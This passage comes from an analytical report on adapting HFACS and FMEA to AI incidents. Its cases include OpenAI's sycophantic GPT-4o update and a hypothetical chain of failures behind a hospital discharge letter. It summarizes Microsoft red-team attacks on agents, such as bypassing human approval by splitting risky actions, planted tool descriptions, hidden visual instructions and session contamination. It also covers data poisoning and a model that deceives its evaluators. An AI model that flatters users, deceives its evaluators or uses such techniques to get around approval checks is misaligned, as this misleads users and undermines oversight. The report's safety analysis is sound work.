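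Reports by professional investigators should be better evidence. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) collected 77 mishaps with medium or large drones from nine investigation bodies, covering 12 years, and found human factors in 42. Decision errors were prominent and tended to occur with problems in the technological environment and adverse mental states. It also found causes at the supervisory, organizational and external levels. The drones were larger than many in civil use, so their operators may have had more supervisors, but trained investigators were also more likely to ask about supervision.

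### A withdrawn chatbot update

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. Ships and drones have at least one person at the controls, but the updated model had nobody in that position because no employee read each reply before a user did.

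OpenAI published two accounts within days. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch. OpenAI acknowledges that sycophantic replies can cause distress, but neither account identifies a particular person who was harmed, so a strict coder might call the case a near miss.

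After initial training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. These signals include correctness, safety and whether users like a response. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

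Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and it went with the results and launched the model.

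The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The table assigns these facts to the 19-category edition of HFACS. The coding is original and treats the model as the one acting.

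| Fact | Level and category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The model flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts | Unsafe acts: decision error | Forced |
| The changed reward signals favored agreeable replies | Preconditions: technological environment | Forced |
| Expert testers felt that something was off | None | None |
| OpenAI launched despite the testers' unease | Unsafe supervision: inadequate supervision | Fair |
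| The evaluations and user tests looked good but did not measure sycophancy | Organizational influences: operational process | Good |
| Behavior problems such as this did not formally block a launch | Organizational influences: operational process | Good |

The flattery fits poorly as a decision error because the model did what its training had rewarded. The reward signals also fit poorly as a precondition because they had shaped the model beforehand and were not part of its surroundings when it replied to users. A coder could instead treat OpenAI's engineers as the front line and record their choice of the new signals as the decision error. But that choice did no damage until the launch, so Reason would have called it latent.

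HFACS has no category for the testers' unease because it covers only what went wrong, and the unease was a defense that partly worked.

"Inadequate supervision" is a fairer code for the launch than the harsher "failure to correct a known problem", even though OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call". The release team could have looked into the testers' concerns before launching, but the harsher code requires a supervisor to know about the deficiency. OpenAI knew about a general risk and the testers' vague impression, and its test results were good. It doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they often had, the decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Once the problem was clear, OpenAI began to correct it the same day. "Failure to correct a known problem" ranked highest among the ship experts, but it is hard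 to establish here because it depends on what people knew and when.

The boundary between supervision and the organization is also unclear. OpenAI writes "we" throughout and doesn't identify who approved the launch. One workable rule is to code a failure as supervisory if it concerned this release, and as organizational if it would have affected any release. By that rule, the decision to launch is supervisory and the missing sycophancy test is organizational. A coder who assumed that the release team designed its own tests could reasonably code both as supervisory.

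HFACS also has no category for defenses that share a weakness. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and the same kind of rating in the user tests that helped justify the launch. If people tend to reward agreeable replies, both steps will favor a sycophantic model. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in these two slices lined up because they had the same cause. The expert testers were a more independent check. OpenAI later promised to give their judgment more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let behavior problems block a launch even when other results look good.

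The coding depends heavily on the later, longer account. Willison (2025), in a blog post named after that account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the earlier one "relatively thin" and compared the later one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The earlier account omits the testers' unease and the choice to launch despite it. A coder who had only that account would have recorded a problem with training and no failure of supervision.

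## Organizational influences within and beyond one company

In HFACS, OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy belongs at the top level, organizational influences, which covers senior managers' decisions about how the whole organization works.

The next table gives invented examples of its three categories, resource management, organizational climate and operational process, in AI companies.

| Category | A company that builds AI | A company that deploys AI |
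|---|---|---|
| Resource management | It spends nearly all its computing power on training and leaves little for safety tests | It buys a system but hires nobody who can evaluate it |
| Organizational climate | Its managers routinely ignore the safety team | Its managers treat employees who question the system as uncooperative |
| Operational process | It pays bonuses for launches and requires no new tests after an update | It raises workloads because the system is supposed to save time |

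The organizational categories apply to AI more easily than the lower levels of HFACS because they describe how people run an organization, whatever it makes. But the categories overlap. If a company's rules let a launch go ahead over the safety team's objections, an analyst could classify that as organizational climate, because it concerns authority, or as operational process, because it is a procedure.

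### Six organizational errors and the disasters behind them

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list of six "unlearned lessons" about organizations, drawn from published research on past disasters. It argues that a model can score well on AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of performance, and still be part of an unsafe system. The HFACS column in the next table is this report's addition.

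| Lesson | Disasters they cite | How it appears in AI | Nearest HFACS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety | Operational process |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release | Operational process |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies release trial versions as infrastructure | Operational process |
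| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists | Organizational climate |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies leave safety to filters and prompts | None |
| Passing responsibility down | The Uber crash, Air France 447, Chernobyl | Users take the blame, and providers disclaim later harm | Organizational climate |

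Silicon Valley Bank is an example of how an organization can lose information it already has. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. But the subsystem differed in the new aircraft in ways that nobody explained to pilots. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on a model's good record in one product to justify using it in another.

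Some of Kroll and colleagues' AI examples are less clearly organizational. In one, a model picked out high-risk patients for extra care, using past health costs as a measure of how sick people were. In the US, less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that this measure would cause it. Kroll and colleagues count this as poor risk perception. A coder would need to know more about how the developers reviewed their work before deciding whether the organization failed or a few designers made an understandable mistake.

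The list is more useful for suggesting what an investigator should look for than for counting errors by category. Chernobyl appears under three of the six lessons, and Kroll and colleagues chose disasters that illustrate their points, so the list can't show which error is most common.

They also criticize the Swiss cheese model as an older model that assumes failure is random. In their view, risk depends on a system's structure and how its parts interact. Suppose a chatbot has two filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful replies. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of harmful replies get past both. If the developers built both filters from the same examples, the filters may miss the same replies and let as many as 10 percent through.

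This is a fair criticism of anyone who simply multiplies the failure rates. It is less fair to Reason, who thought management decisions created many of the holes, which means they aren't random. HFACS still has part of the problem because it has no category for a weakness that two defenses share, as with OpenAI's launch.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers intended. This point is harder to answer because a coder who looks for a failure at each level may find nothing to record. Their fifth lesson therefore has no HFACS category.

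### One hospital letter and four companies

HFACS also assumes that one chain of command connects the person who made the mistake to a supervisor and then to senior management. But AI systems often pass through several companies. One may supply data, another train a model, a third build an application on it, and a fourth use the application.

In an invented case, a hospital uses a tool that drafts discharge letters from patients' records. A doctor checks and signs each letter. A small company built the tool on a large developer's language model, and the developer trained the latest version of that model partly on records from a data supplier. One letter tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped. The doctor doesn't notice the error, and the patient takes the drug and has a serious bleed.

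Investigators find that the new version of the model often lists stopped drugs as current. They trace the bleed to four decisions, each made by a different organization.

| Decision | Category where it was made | Where it became a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| The data supplier skipped a check on whether its records marked stopped drugs correctly | Operational process | At the developer, where engineers trained the model on faulty records |
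| The developer retired the old version early to save computing power | Resource management | At the tool's builder, where engineers had two weeks to switch |
| The builder had no procedure for retesting the tool after a model change | Operational process | At the hospital, where the doctor had a less reliable tool |
| The hospital raised the number of patients each doctor discharged | Operational process | At the same hospital, where the doctor had less time for each letter |

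Only the hospital's own decision follows the causal path in HFACS. Each of the others was an organizational decision in one company that became part of the conditions under which the next company's employees worked.

If a coder fills in a single HFACS chart for the hospital, the doctor's oversight is the unsafe act and the discharge target is the only organizational cause. The other three companies' decisions appear as a single entry, a faulty tool, under "technological environment." A coder who filled in a chart for each company would record four organizational causes of the same bleed. The choice also affects the remedy. The hospital's chart suggests giving doctors more time, while the builder's suggests retesting the tool after every model change, which would protect patients at every hospital that uses it.

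Kroll and colleagues expect blame to fall on the last person in the chain. In their medical example, a chatbot recommends drugs a patient should not have, and people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake. They call such a person a "moral crumple zone", researcher M. C. Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure.

The Defense Department requires coders to look for an organizational failure behind any problem in the technological environment, and this rule would help somewhat. An investigator who followed it might ask whether the hospital's contract required the builder to announce model changes. That question is useful for examining the hospital, but it doesn't address why the developer retired the old version.

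*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that AI teams often have no named owner for failures at the boundaries between systems, and that existing classifications, which focus on single systems, rarely cover these failures. It matches each group of failures to a publicly documented incident. These incidents are evidence that such failures happen, but one incident per group can't show how common they are or whether a named owner would have prevented them.

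Public reports may also miss much of what the companies in the middle know. In the hospital case, a news story about the bleed would probably leave out the two-week deadline, but the tool builder's engineers could tell an investigator about it. Developers' accounts need checking too. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) combines interviews and surveys of developers who build on other people's models with an analysis of 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, because interviews and surveys alone can't show whether developers' concerns match documented failures.

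### A fifth level for outside influences

Other industries have dealt with causes outside the organization by adding a level above organizational influences. Reinach and Viale (2006), in *Application of a human error framework to conduct train accident/incident investigations*, did this for six accidents in rail yards where workers on the ground controlled locomotives remotely. Their fifth level, "outside factors", has one category for the regulatory environment and another for the economic, political, social and legal environment.

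One modified version of HFACS also adds a category to the organizational level for senior managers who break the company's own procedures or the government's rules. The original HFACS has categories for violations by operators and supervisors but not by executives. The added category would be useful for AI companies, for instance if an executive ordered a launch before a mandatory safety review had finished.

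Reinach and Viale found 36 probable contributing factors in the six accidents, including six supervisory and nine organizational ones, but their breakdown lists none on the new outside level. Regulation and economics may have played no part, or the study may have missed their influence, because the researchers interviewed railroad workers and managers and the work belonged to a research program of the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's regulator. Coders can record evidence about a regulator on the extra level, but they still have to collect it.

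*The evolution of the HFACS method used in analysis of marine accidents* (Kaptan, Sarialioğlu and colleagues) compares five editions of HFACS made for shipping. The general maritime edition, HFACS-MA, draws on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster and on international guidelines for investigators. Its level for factors outside the company covers gaps in legislation, failures by the authorities that administer the rules, and design flaws. An edition for collisions between icebreakers and the ships they assist adds social factors. It also counts differences between national rules as a legislative gap, since Russia, Finland, Canada and China all have their own rules for Arctic navigation. A company that offers one AI system in several countries also has to deal with different national rules.

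A fifth level would let a coder record that Arizona had no safety review before the Uber crash, a factor that fits nowhere in the original HFACS. In the hospital case, the coder could also record that no law required the developer to warn hospitals about model changes.

The level is much less useful for analyzing the supply chain. A coder using HFACS-MA could enter the faulty language model as a design flaw, but that one entry wouldn't show whether an engineer at the developer made an error, a supervisor approved a bad test or an executive cut the schedule. Investigators could keep those details by charting each company separately and linking the charts where one company's decision becomes another's precondition. But they would need records from every company, and a supplier may have little reason to share them.

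The fifth level also differs between editions, so analysts can't simply compare its totals across them. In the edition for passenger ships, it covers operating conditions such as weather. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* (Luo, Liu and Qiu, 2022) lists a chemical-industry edition whose fifth level covers failures in the emergency response.

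Only the icebreaker edition of HFACS changed the organizational level. Kaptan and colleagues cite an earlier review's explanation that the level needed little change because investigators focus mainly on active failures. That explanation is not very reassuring, since a category can look adequate just because few people use it.

### Organizational causes in 202 incidents

The most relevant counts for AI come from *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, which covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. The reports came from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Two researchers coded the reports separately in weekly batches and met to settle disagreements. They could assign several causes and several responsible parties to each incident, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

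| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational | 117 | 58% |
| Human, mostly people abusing AI tools | 69 | 34% |
| Technical, such as errors and bias | 25 | 12% |
| No information | 15 | 7% |
| Developers building in a harmful function | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |

The researchers held AI developers and their partners responsible in 67 incidents, malicious people in 51, corporate AI adopters in 38, government adopters in 20, and the algorithm itself in only 14.

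Despite the 58 percent figure, the seven organizational categories suggest that the kind of organizational cause HFACS describes is not present in most AI incidents.

| Organizational cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Lack of informed consent or transparency | 81 |
| Breaking the law | 32 |
| Poor business ethics | 22 |
| Media platforms' lack of an AI policy | 12 |
| Weak data protection | 6 |
| Vague policy statements | 6 |
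| No fail-safe measures | 4 |

Lack of consent or transparency appears in 81 of the 117 incidents. When a company trains a model on people's posts without telling them, the failure to tell them is largely the incident itself, so an HFACS coder would still look for the incentives or missing checks that led to it. Missing fail-safe measures are closer to a latent condition in Reason's sense, but they appear in only four incidents. In one, the US retailer Rite Aid used facial recognition without reasonable precautions, which led to false accusations of theft against customers.

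The choice of incidents also affects the totals, since a sample of privacy and ethics cases is bound to include many consent problems. The study also included controversies and official investigations. It found concrete harm in only 90 of the 202 incidents, so many of the others would not count as AI incidents under the definition used here.

Very few reports came from inside the companies. AI developers disclosed six of the incidents, organizations using AI four, and whistleblowers three. The study acknowledges that it cannot fully work out the internal decisions behind the incidents. The figure of 117 therefore shows how often outsiders could attribute an incident to a company's conduct, but offers little evidence of why the company behaved that way.

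Media platforms, which were involved in 12 of the incidents, are another kind of company in the supply chain. In one of these incidents, a deepfake scam video spread widely on TikTok. The researchers blamed the platform's lack of controls, although a platform can host such a video without having built the AI tool or used it to make the video.

### Whether organizational causes explain too much

A skeptic could say that investigators will find organizational causes behind any accident, because every company has deadlines, a limited budget and a few ignored warnings. Kroll and colleagues inadvertently strengthen this objection when they write that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely within the information technology sector". If nearly every software company is in a rush, finding that one was rushing before an incident doesn't explain much.

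Testing such a cause requires a comparison with cases where nothing went wrong. Suppose investigators find that severe deadline pressure preceded 45 of 50 harmful AI releases. If it also preceded 90 of 100 harmless releases, the rate is 90% in both groups, so deadline pressure doesn't distinguish them. If it preceded only 30 of the 100 harmless releases, the odds of deadline pressure are 21 times as high among the harmful releases, which would be strong evidence of a link. Kroll and colleagues, Reinach and Viale, and the study of 202 incidents all lack such a comparison.

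The best reply is that a cause can be common and still be worth removing. Correcting the hospital's letter about the blood thinner would help one patient. A procedure for retesting the tool after every model change could also catch future errors that nobody predicted, such as one about an allergy or a dose.

Kroll and colleagues support this reply with site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. A company decides in advance how much failure it will accept, and engineers can delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Executives can often override the limit, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterward. Kroll and colleagues credit this approach with much of the reliability of large online platforms, but concede that it depends on leaders who value a reputation for reliability.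 A company loses money when its own service goes down, but it may lose little when its AI system harms someone else, so they think regulation may be needed in that case.

Both the objection and the reply seem right, and which one applies depends on how specific the cause is. Reinach and Viale's distinction between "probable" and "possible" factors is a useful first filter. They called a factor probable if they were reasonably confident that it had contributed, based on whether their sources agreed, whether a second source confirmed it and how reliable the evidence was. They called it possible if it rested only on interviews or their own understanding of the accident.

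This keeps out speculation, but a well-documented deadline can still be irrelevant to the incident. Coders could also be required to name a particular decision and explain how a different one would probably have prevented the incident. "Weak safety culture" would count only if the coder could tie it to such a decision. The tool builder's lack of a retesting procedure would count if a retest would have revealed that the new model listed stopped drugs as current.

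## Failure mode and effects analysis of learned systems

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) helps a company decide, before anyone gets hurt, which errors to look for when it retests its AI tool after each model change. A team lists the ways each part of the system could fail, works out the causes and effects, and ranks the failures by risk. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates FMEA to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

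### The seven steps

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide the method into seven steps:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. Identify the failure modes of each one, meaning the particular ways it could go wrong.
3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its severity, S, from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, O, from 1 to 10.
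5. Identify the checks that could reveal the failure and score detection, D, from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the scores to get the risk priority number, S × O × D, which can be anything from 1 to 1,000.
7. Choose remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection scale is easy to misread because a 10 means that a failure will probably go unnoticed. Rismani and colleagues reverse it, describing 10 as the most likely to be detected, and a sentence in Barsalou's paper contains the same error. A team that followed either description would give its best-monitored failures the highest priority.

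Whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect also depends on which part of the system the team is analyzing. In the invented mammogram case, the low score is a failure mode of the software, an effect of the gap in its training data, and a cause of the radiologist's wrong decision.

### A medical example, from 240 to 48

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) work through a simplified hospital process. A scanner produces an image of a cancer patient, a learned system marks possible tumors, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The table shows some of their scores.

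| Step | Cause of failure | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks tumors | The model is not robust | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| | The input is unsuitable | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| | The hardware fails | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Physicians interpret the result | Human error | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| | The software's output is wrong | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |

A model is not robust if small changes to its input can make its output wrong. Mercolli and colleagues showed this with a model that outlines the liver on scans. It did well on ordinary test images, but its outlines became much worse after they added noise that a person would hardly notice.

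This cause has a severity score of 8 because a missed tumor can lead to the wrong treatment. Its occurrence score is only 3 because ordinary scans don't contain carefully designed noise. Its detection score is 10 because the hospital might decide on treatment without an experienced specialist reviewing the images. The first round of scoring deliberately leaves out any checks the hospital already has.

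In a second round, Mercolli and colleagues would lower the detection score, D, because a wrong output harms the patient only if the physicians fail to notice it. They don't give a new number, but their table gives wrong software output a detection score of 2 at the physicians' step, which would make the result 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. If rushed physicians missed more errors and D were 5, the result would be 120. Severity stays at 8 because an unnoticed tumor does the same damage as before, and occurrence stays at 3 because the physicians' check doesn't change the model.

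The reduction to 48 is justified only if the physicians judge the images independently, which the radiologist in the mammogram case did not. Mercolli and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single check. They suggest that hospitals also build their own test set, including corrupted and deliberately misleading images, and run it regularly and after software updates.

### How failure modes become incident codes

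An FMEA team starts with a part or a step and works forward to the accidents its failure could cause, while an HFACS coder works back from an accident that has happened. FMEA ranks failures, which HFACS doesn't do, but FMEA has no levels for supervision or the organization. If a hospital's managers stopped specialists from reviewing scans, an FMEA might show this only as a high detection score, meaning that errors are unlikely to be caught.

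A list of failure modes can still be useful after an accident. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) defines a failure taxonomy as a catalogue of failure modes whose entries are "failure codes". An analyst examining an incident records which codes apply and the evidence for them. The hospital could turn "the input is unsuitable" into a code by defining which scans the software accepts. An analyst could then check the scan from an incident against that definition. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) similarly labels incidents by their technical causes, so that developers can look up how systems like theirs have failed.

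A list of failures written in advance is bound to have gaps. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares the failures that two English hospital teams listed for prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics with later incident reports. Over three years, the hospitals' database recorded 22 relevant incidents, and only 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. If the hospitals had used the lists as incident codes, 41 percent of the incidents would have had no code. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to include a code for "other" and to review what coders put there.

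Coded incidents can also improve the scores, but the counts are easy to misuse. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes MAST, a list of 14 failure modes based on more than 200 records of AI agents working in teams. Specification problems made up 42 percent of the failures, misalignment between agents 37 percent, and problems with checking the work 21 percent. An occurrence score requires a failure rate, which these shares don't provide. The 42 percent figure could describe a system that fails once in a thousand runs or one that fails half the time.

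### Microsoft's lists

Microsoft has published failure-mode lists for AI since 2019. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintended ones. In one of the attacks, researchers added malicious records to the data for a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. These records made up 8 percent of the data and changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients.

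Microsoft's engineers used the list to look for threats before releasing a system, and its security responders used it to classify vulnerabilities already found. The same entries therefore served both as predictions and as classification codes. However, the list mixes model failures with omissions by developers. "Distributional shifts", in which a system can't adapt to conditions that differ from those in testing, is a model failure and would suit the mammogram case. "Incomplete testing" is an omission by developers, which HFACS would put at a higher level.

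The 2019 list is now mainly of historical interest because it predates AI agents that use tools and remember past sessions. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out an FMEA of existing and expected agents for its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025). The taxonomy includes new failures, such as one agent impersonating another, and older ones that agents make worse, such as false entries in a system's memory.

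A year of attacks on deployed agents then tested these predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the attacks confirmed some, falsified others and revealed failures nobody had expected. It adds seven failure modes, including these:

- **Supply chain compromise.** A third-party tool comes with a description in plain language that changes how the agent behaves, without any malicious code.
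- **Visual attack.** An agent that operates a computer through its screen reads instructions too small for a person to see.
- **Session contamination.** An attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later decisions.

The red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. Its methods included wearing people down with requests and splitting a risky action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft describes the frequency as "very high" but gives no rate. Even a precise rate would show only how often skilled attackers succeed when they try, while an occurrence score also depends on how often anyone tries.

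### FMEA in audits and in practitioners' eyes

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) made FMEA part of a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. The auditors begin the FMEA while they are still mapping the system and the people involved. They use its priorities to decide what to test, then update it with the results.

The paper illustrates this with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It would fail mostly for people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms. The auditors would test for this and might recommend more varied training data and a button to turn the feature on. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might cancel the project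 after the audit. The examples show how an audit would work but aren't evidence that it prevents harm.

To learn how practitioners might respond to such methods, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. The participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and the interviewers walked them through FMEA. Most liked its structure and could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot giving worse answers to people from poorer zip codes. They were less sure whether they could name all of them, or whether they should score harm to the company or to the public. Some doubted that FMEA would work for a model with no defined use. One product manager said FMEA was so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

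These were first impressions, since nobody in the study completed an FMEA. The models have also changed a lot since 2022, but how to analyze a system with no fixed use is now a more pressing question because general-purpose models are so common.

### Sorting 10,453 agent failures by severity

A June 2026 system applies FMEA to failures that have already happened. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, designed it for companies whose monitoring produces more warnings than people can read. It assesses each failure on three factors:

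- **Severity**, the consequences for the system, its users and the organization.
- **Probability**, how likely the failure is to happen or recur.
- **Exposure**, how much of the system it affects and for how long.

Exposure replaces FMEA's detection score, which makes sense because a monitor has already detected the failure. The severity levels come from a US military safety standard. Level 1 (catastrophic) stops the automated process. Level 2 (critical) requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. Level 3 (marginal) gets occasional sampling, and software handles level 4 (negligible).

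Boston and colleagues tested the design on an AI system that checks companies' financial documents for an audit. They created 120 sets of ten documents and planted one error, such as a wrong quantity, in each of 100 sets. They also ran clean versions of those 100 sets, for 220 runs in total. The audit system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the part that was supposed to compare documents never received any.

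| What the monitor checked | Findings | Level | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether extracted data matched the document | 10,057 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual documents within a run (two monitors) | 79 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual timing compared with other runs | 74 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Missing data compared with other runs | 23 | 2 | People |
| Whether the system processed every expected document | 220 | 2 | People |

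People would have to review only 243 of the 10,453 findings, a 43-fold reduction, but 220 of the 243 were false alarms. The test software had counted hidden files created by Apple computers, so the monitor's expected count was 20 documents in each run when only ten were real. Boston and colleagues point out that the reduction would be 445-fold without these findings, but a larger reduction is an improvement only if the findings that people no longer see are safe to ignore.

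The level 3 findings weren't entirely safe to ignore here, because nearly all of them came from the invoice defect, which was real and serious. The defect helped to hide the planted errors so completely that the monitors' results for runs with and without errors were indistinguishable. The sorting rules sent all of these findings to automatic tracking. Someone should read at least one of the 10,057 reports of this defect, though not all of them, so grouping identical findings before ranking them would probably have helped more.

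The experiment also didn't test the three-factor design. Boston and colleagues used severity alone, because a single test system couldn't provide realistic figures for probability and exposure. Each finding's severity level matched the one the designers had suggested in advance for its monitor. The results therefore show that the rules sent findings where the designers intended, but not that the severity levels were right.

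### Why the product is hard to interpret

The scores in FMEA are rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by two other rankings gives a number with no fixed meaning. The medical model scored 8 × 3 × 10 = 240. Quality Digest (2020) describes a manufacturing defect that could kill a customer, with severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3, which also gives 240. The defect is deadlier and more frequent, but inspectors usually catch it, and the equal scores don't show that the two are equally risky.

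Scores can be far from proportional to the quantities they represent, as Mercolli and colleagues' scales show. An occurrence score of 1 means a failure happens less than 0.01 percent of the time, and a 10 means more than 5 percent, so a tenfold rise in the score covers at least a 500-fold rise in frequency. For detection, the same tenfold rise covers at least a 2,000-fold increase in the chance of missing the failure.

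Shebl and colleagues list further problems. The product can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, so different failures often tie. Small changes in a score also have uneven effects. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product when the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 when they are 3 and 8.

The car industry's answer was to stop multiplying. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes a handbook, written by the American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA, that replaces the risk priority number with "Action Priority" tables. A team looks up its three scores and finds a priority of high, medium or low. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares two failures that both score 120:

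| Failure | S | O | D | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens someone's life, but checks are excellent | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| Customers barely notice it, and nothing detects it | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

If the priority is high, the team must act or write down a strong reason why the current measures are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and a low priority requires neither. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations of scores and compared the tables with a common rule that requires action when the product of the scores is at least 100. Addressing high and medium priorities required about as many actions as that rule, and addressing only high priorities required fewer. Scores in real analyses aren't random, so a company's workload could change more.

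The tables handle ties between deadly and trivial failures well. They still reflect a judgment about what matters most, but anyone can read and dispute it, whereas the product weights the three scores equally without a reason. Other fields have been slower to change. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, for example, still ranks risks by S × O × D.

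Putting severity first also makes the severity scores more important, and those for AI agents are still rough. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate 12 example agent failures as critical or high and state that the ratings are illustrative. One of their severity criteria is whether someone could detect the failure before it does harm. FMEA already scores detection separately, so a team that used these ratings in one would count detection twice.

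Another solution is to multiply real rates instead of scores. If the software misses a tumor in 0.1 percent of scans and physicians overlook 5 percent of those misses, about five patients in every 100,000 will have an unnoticed tumor. That number has a clear meaning, but the hospital has to know both rates.

### Guessing how often a model will fail

For learned systems, these rates are often guesses. One researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that people can't tell whether some risks are 10 percent or 90 percent likely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies FMEA to a model that learns to deceive its evaluators because its training rewards outputs that trick them. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the chance of detection as extremely low and the occurrence as "low but non-zero". If severity and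 detection both score 10, an occurrence score of 1 gives a risk priority number of 100, and a score of 3 gives 300. The ranking of this failure would therefore depend almost entirely on the occurrence score, for which nobody has good data.

Experience with an ordinary process doesn't guarantee good estimates either. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied expected most of their failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or staff may have left many incidents unreported.

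Testing can replace some of the guesswork, but confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails on fewer than 0.01 percent of scans, a hospital would need to test it on about 30,000 representative scans with no failures. For a limit of 5 percent, about 60 scans would be enough.

A model update can make the results of a failure mode and effects analysis out of date. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, note that any change to a design can make earlier safety analyses obsolete. In the invented case of the discharge letters, the tool's builder might have measured how often the old model listed stopped drugs as current and given the failure a low occurrence score. That score would have stayed in the spreadsheet even after the new model made the error common.

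Mercolli and colleagues' test set partly addresses this problem, because a hospital can rerun it after each update and revise the scores. For failures too rare or too new to measure, Touzet and colleagues recommend collecting experts' estimates in a structured way and using a range of values rather than a single one. A range would show that a deceptive model's place in the ranking is uncertain, though it wouldn't make the guess about that model more accurate.

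### Failures that belong to no component

FMEA also requires a team to divide a system into parts or steps. This is hard inside a learned model, where, as one researcher told Rismani and colleagues, "the boundaries are not there anymore". A function such as recognizing a tumor is spread across many learned values.

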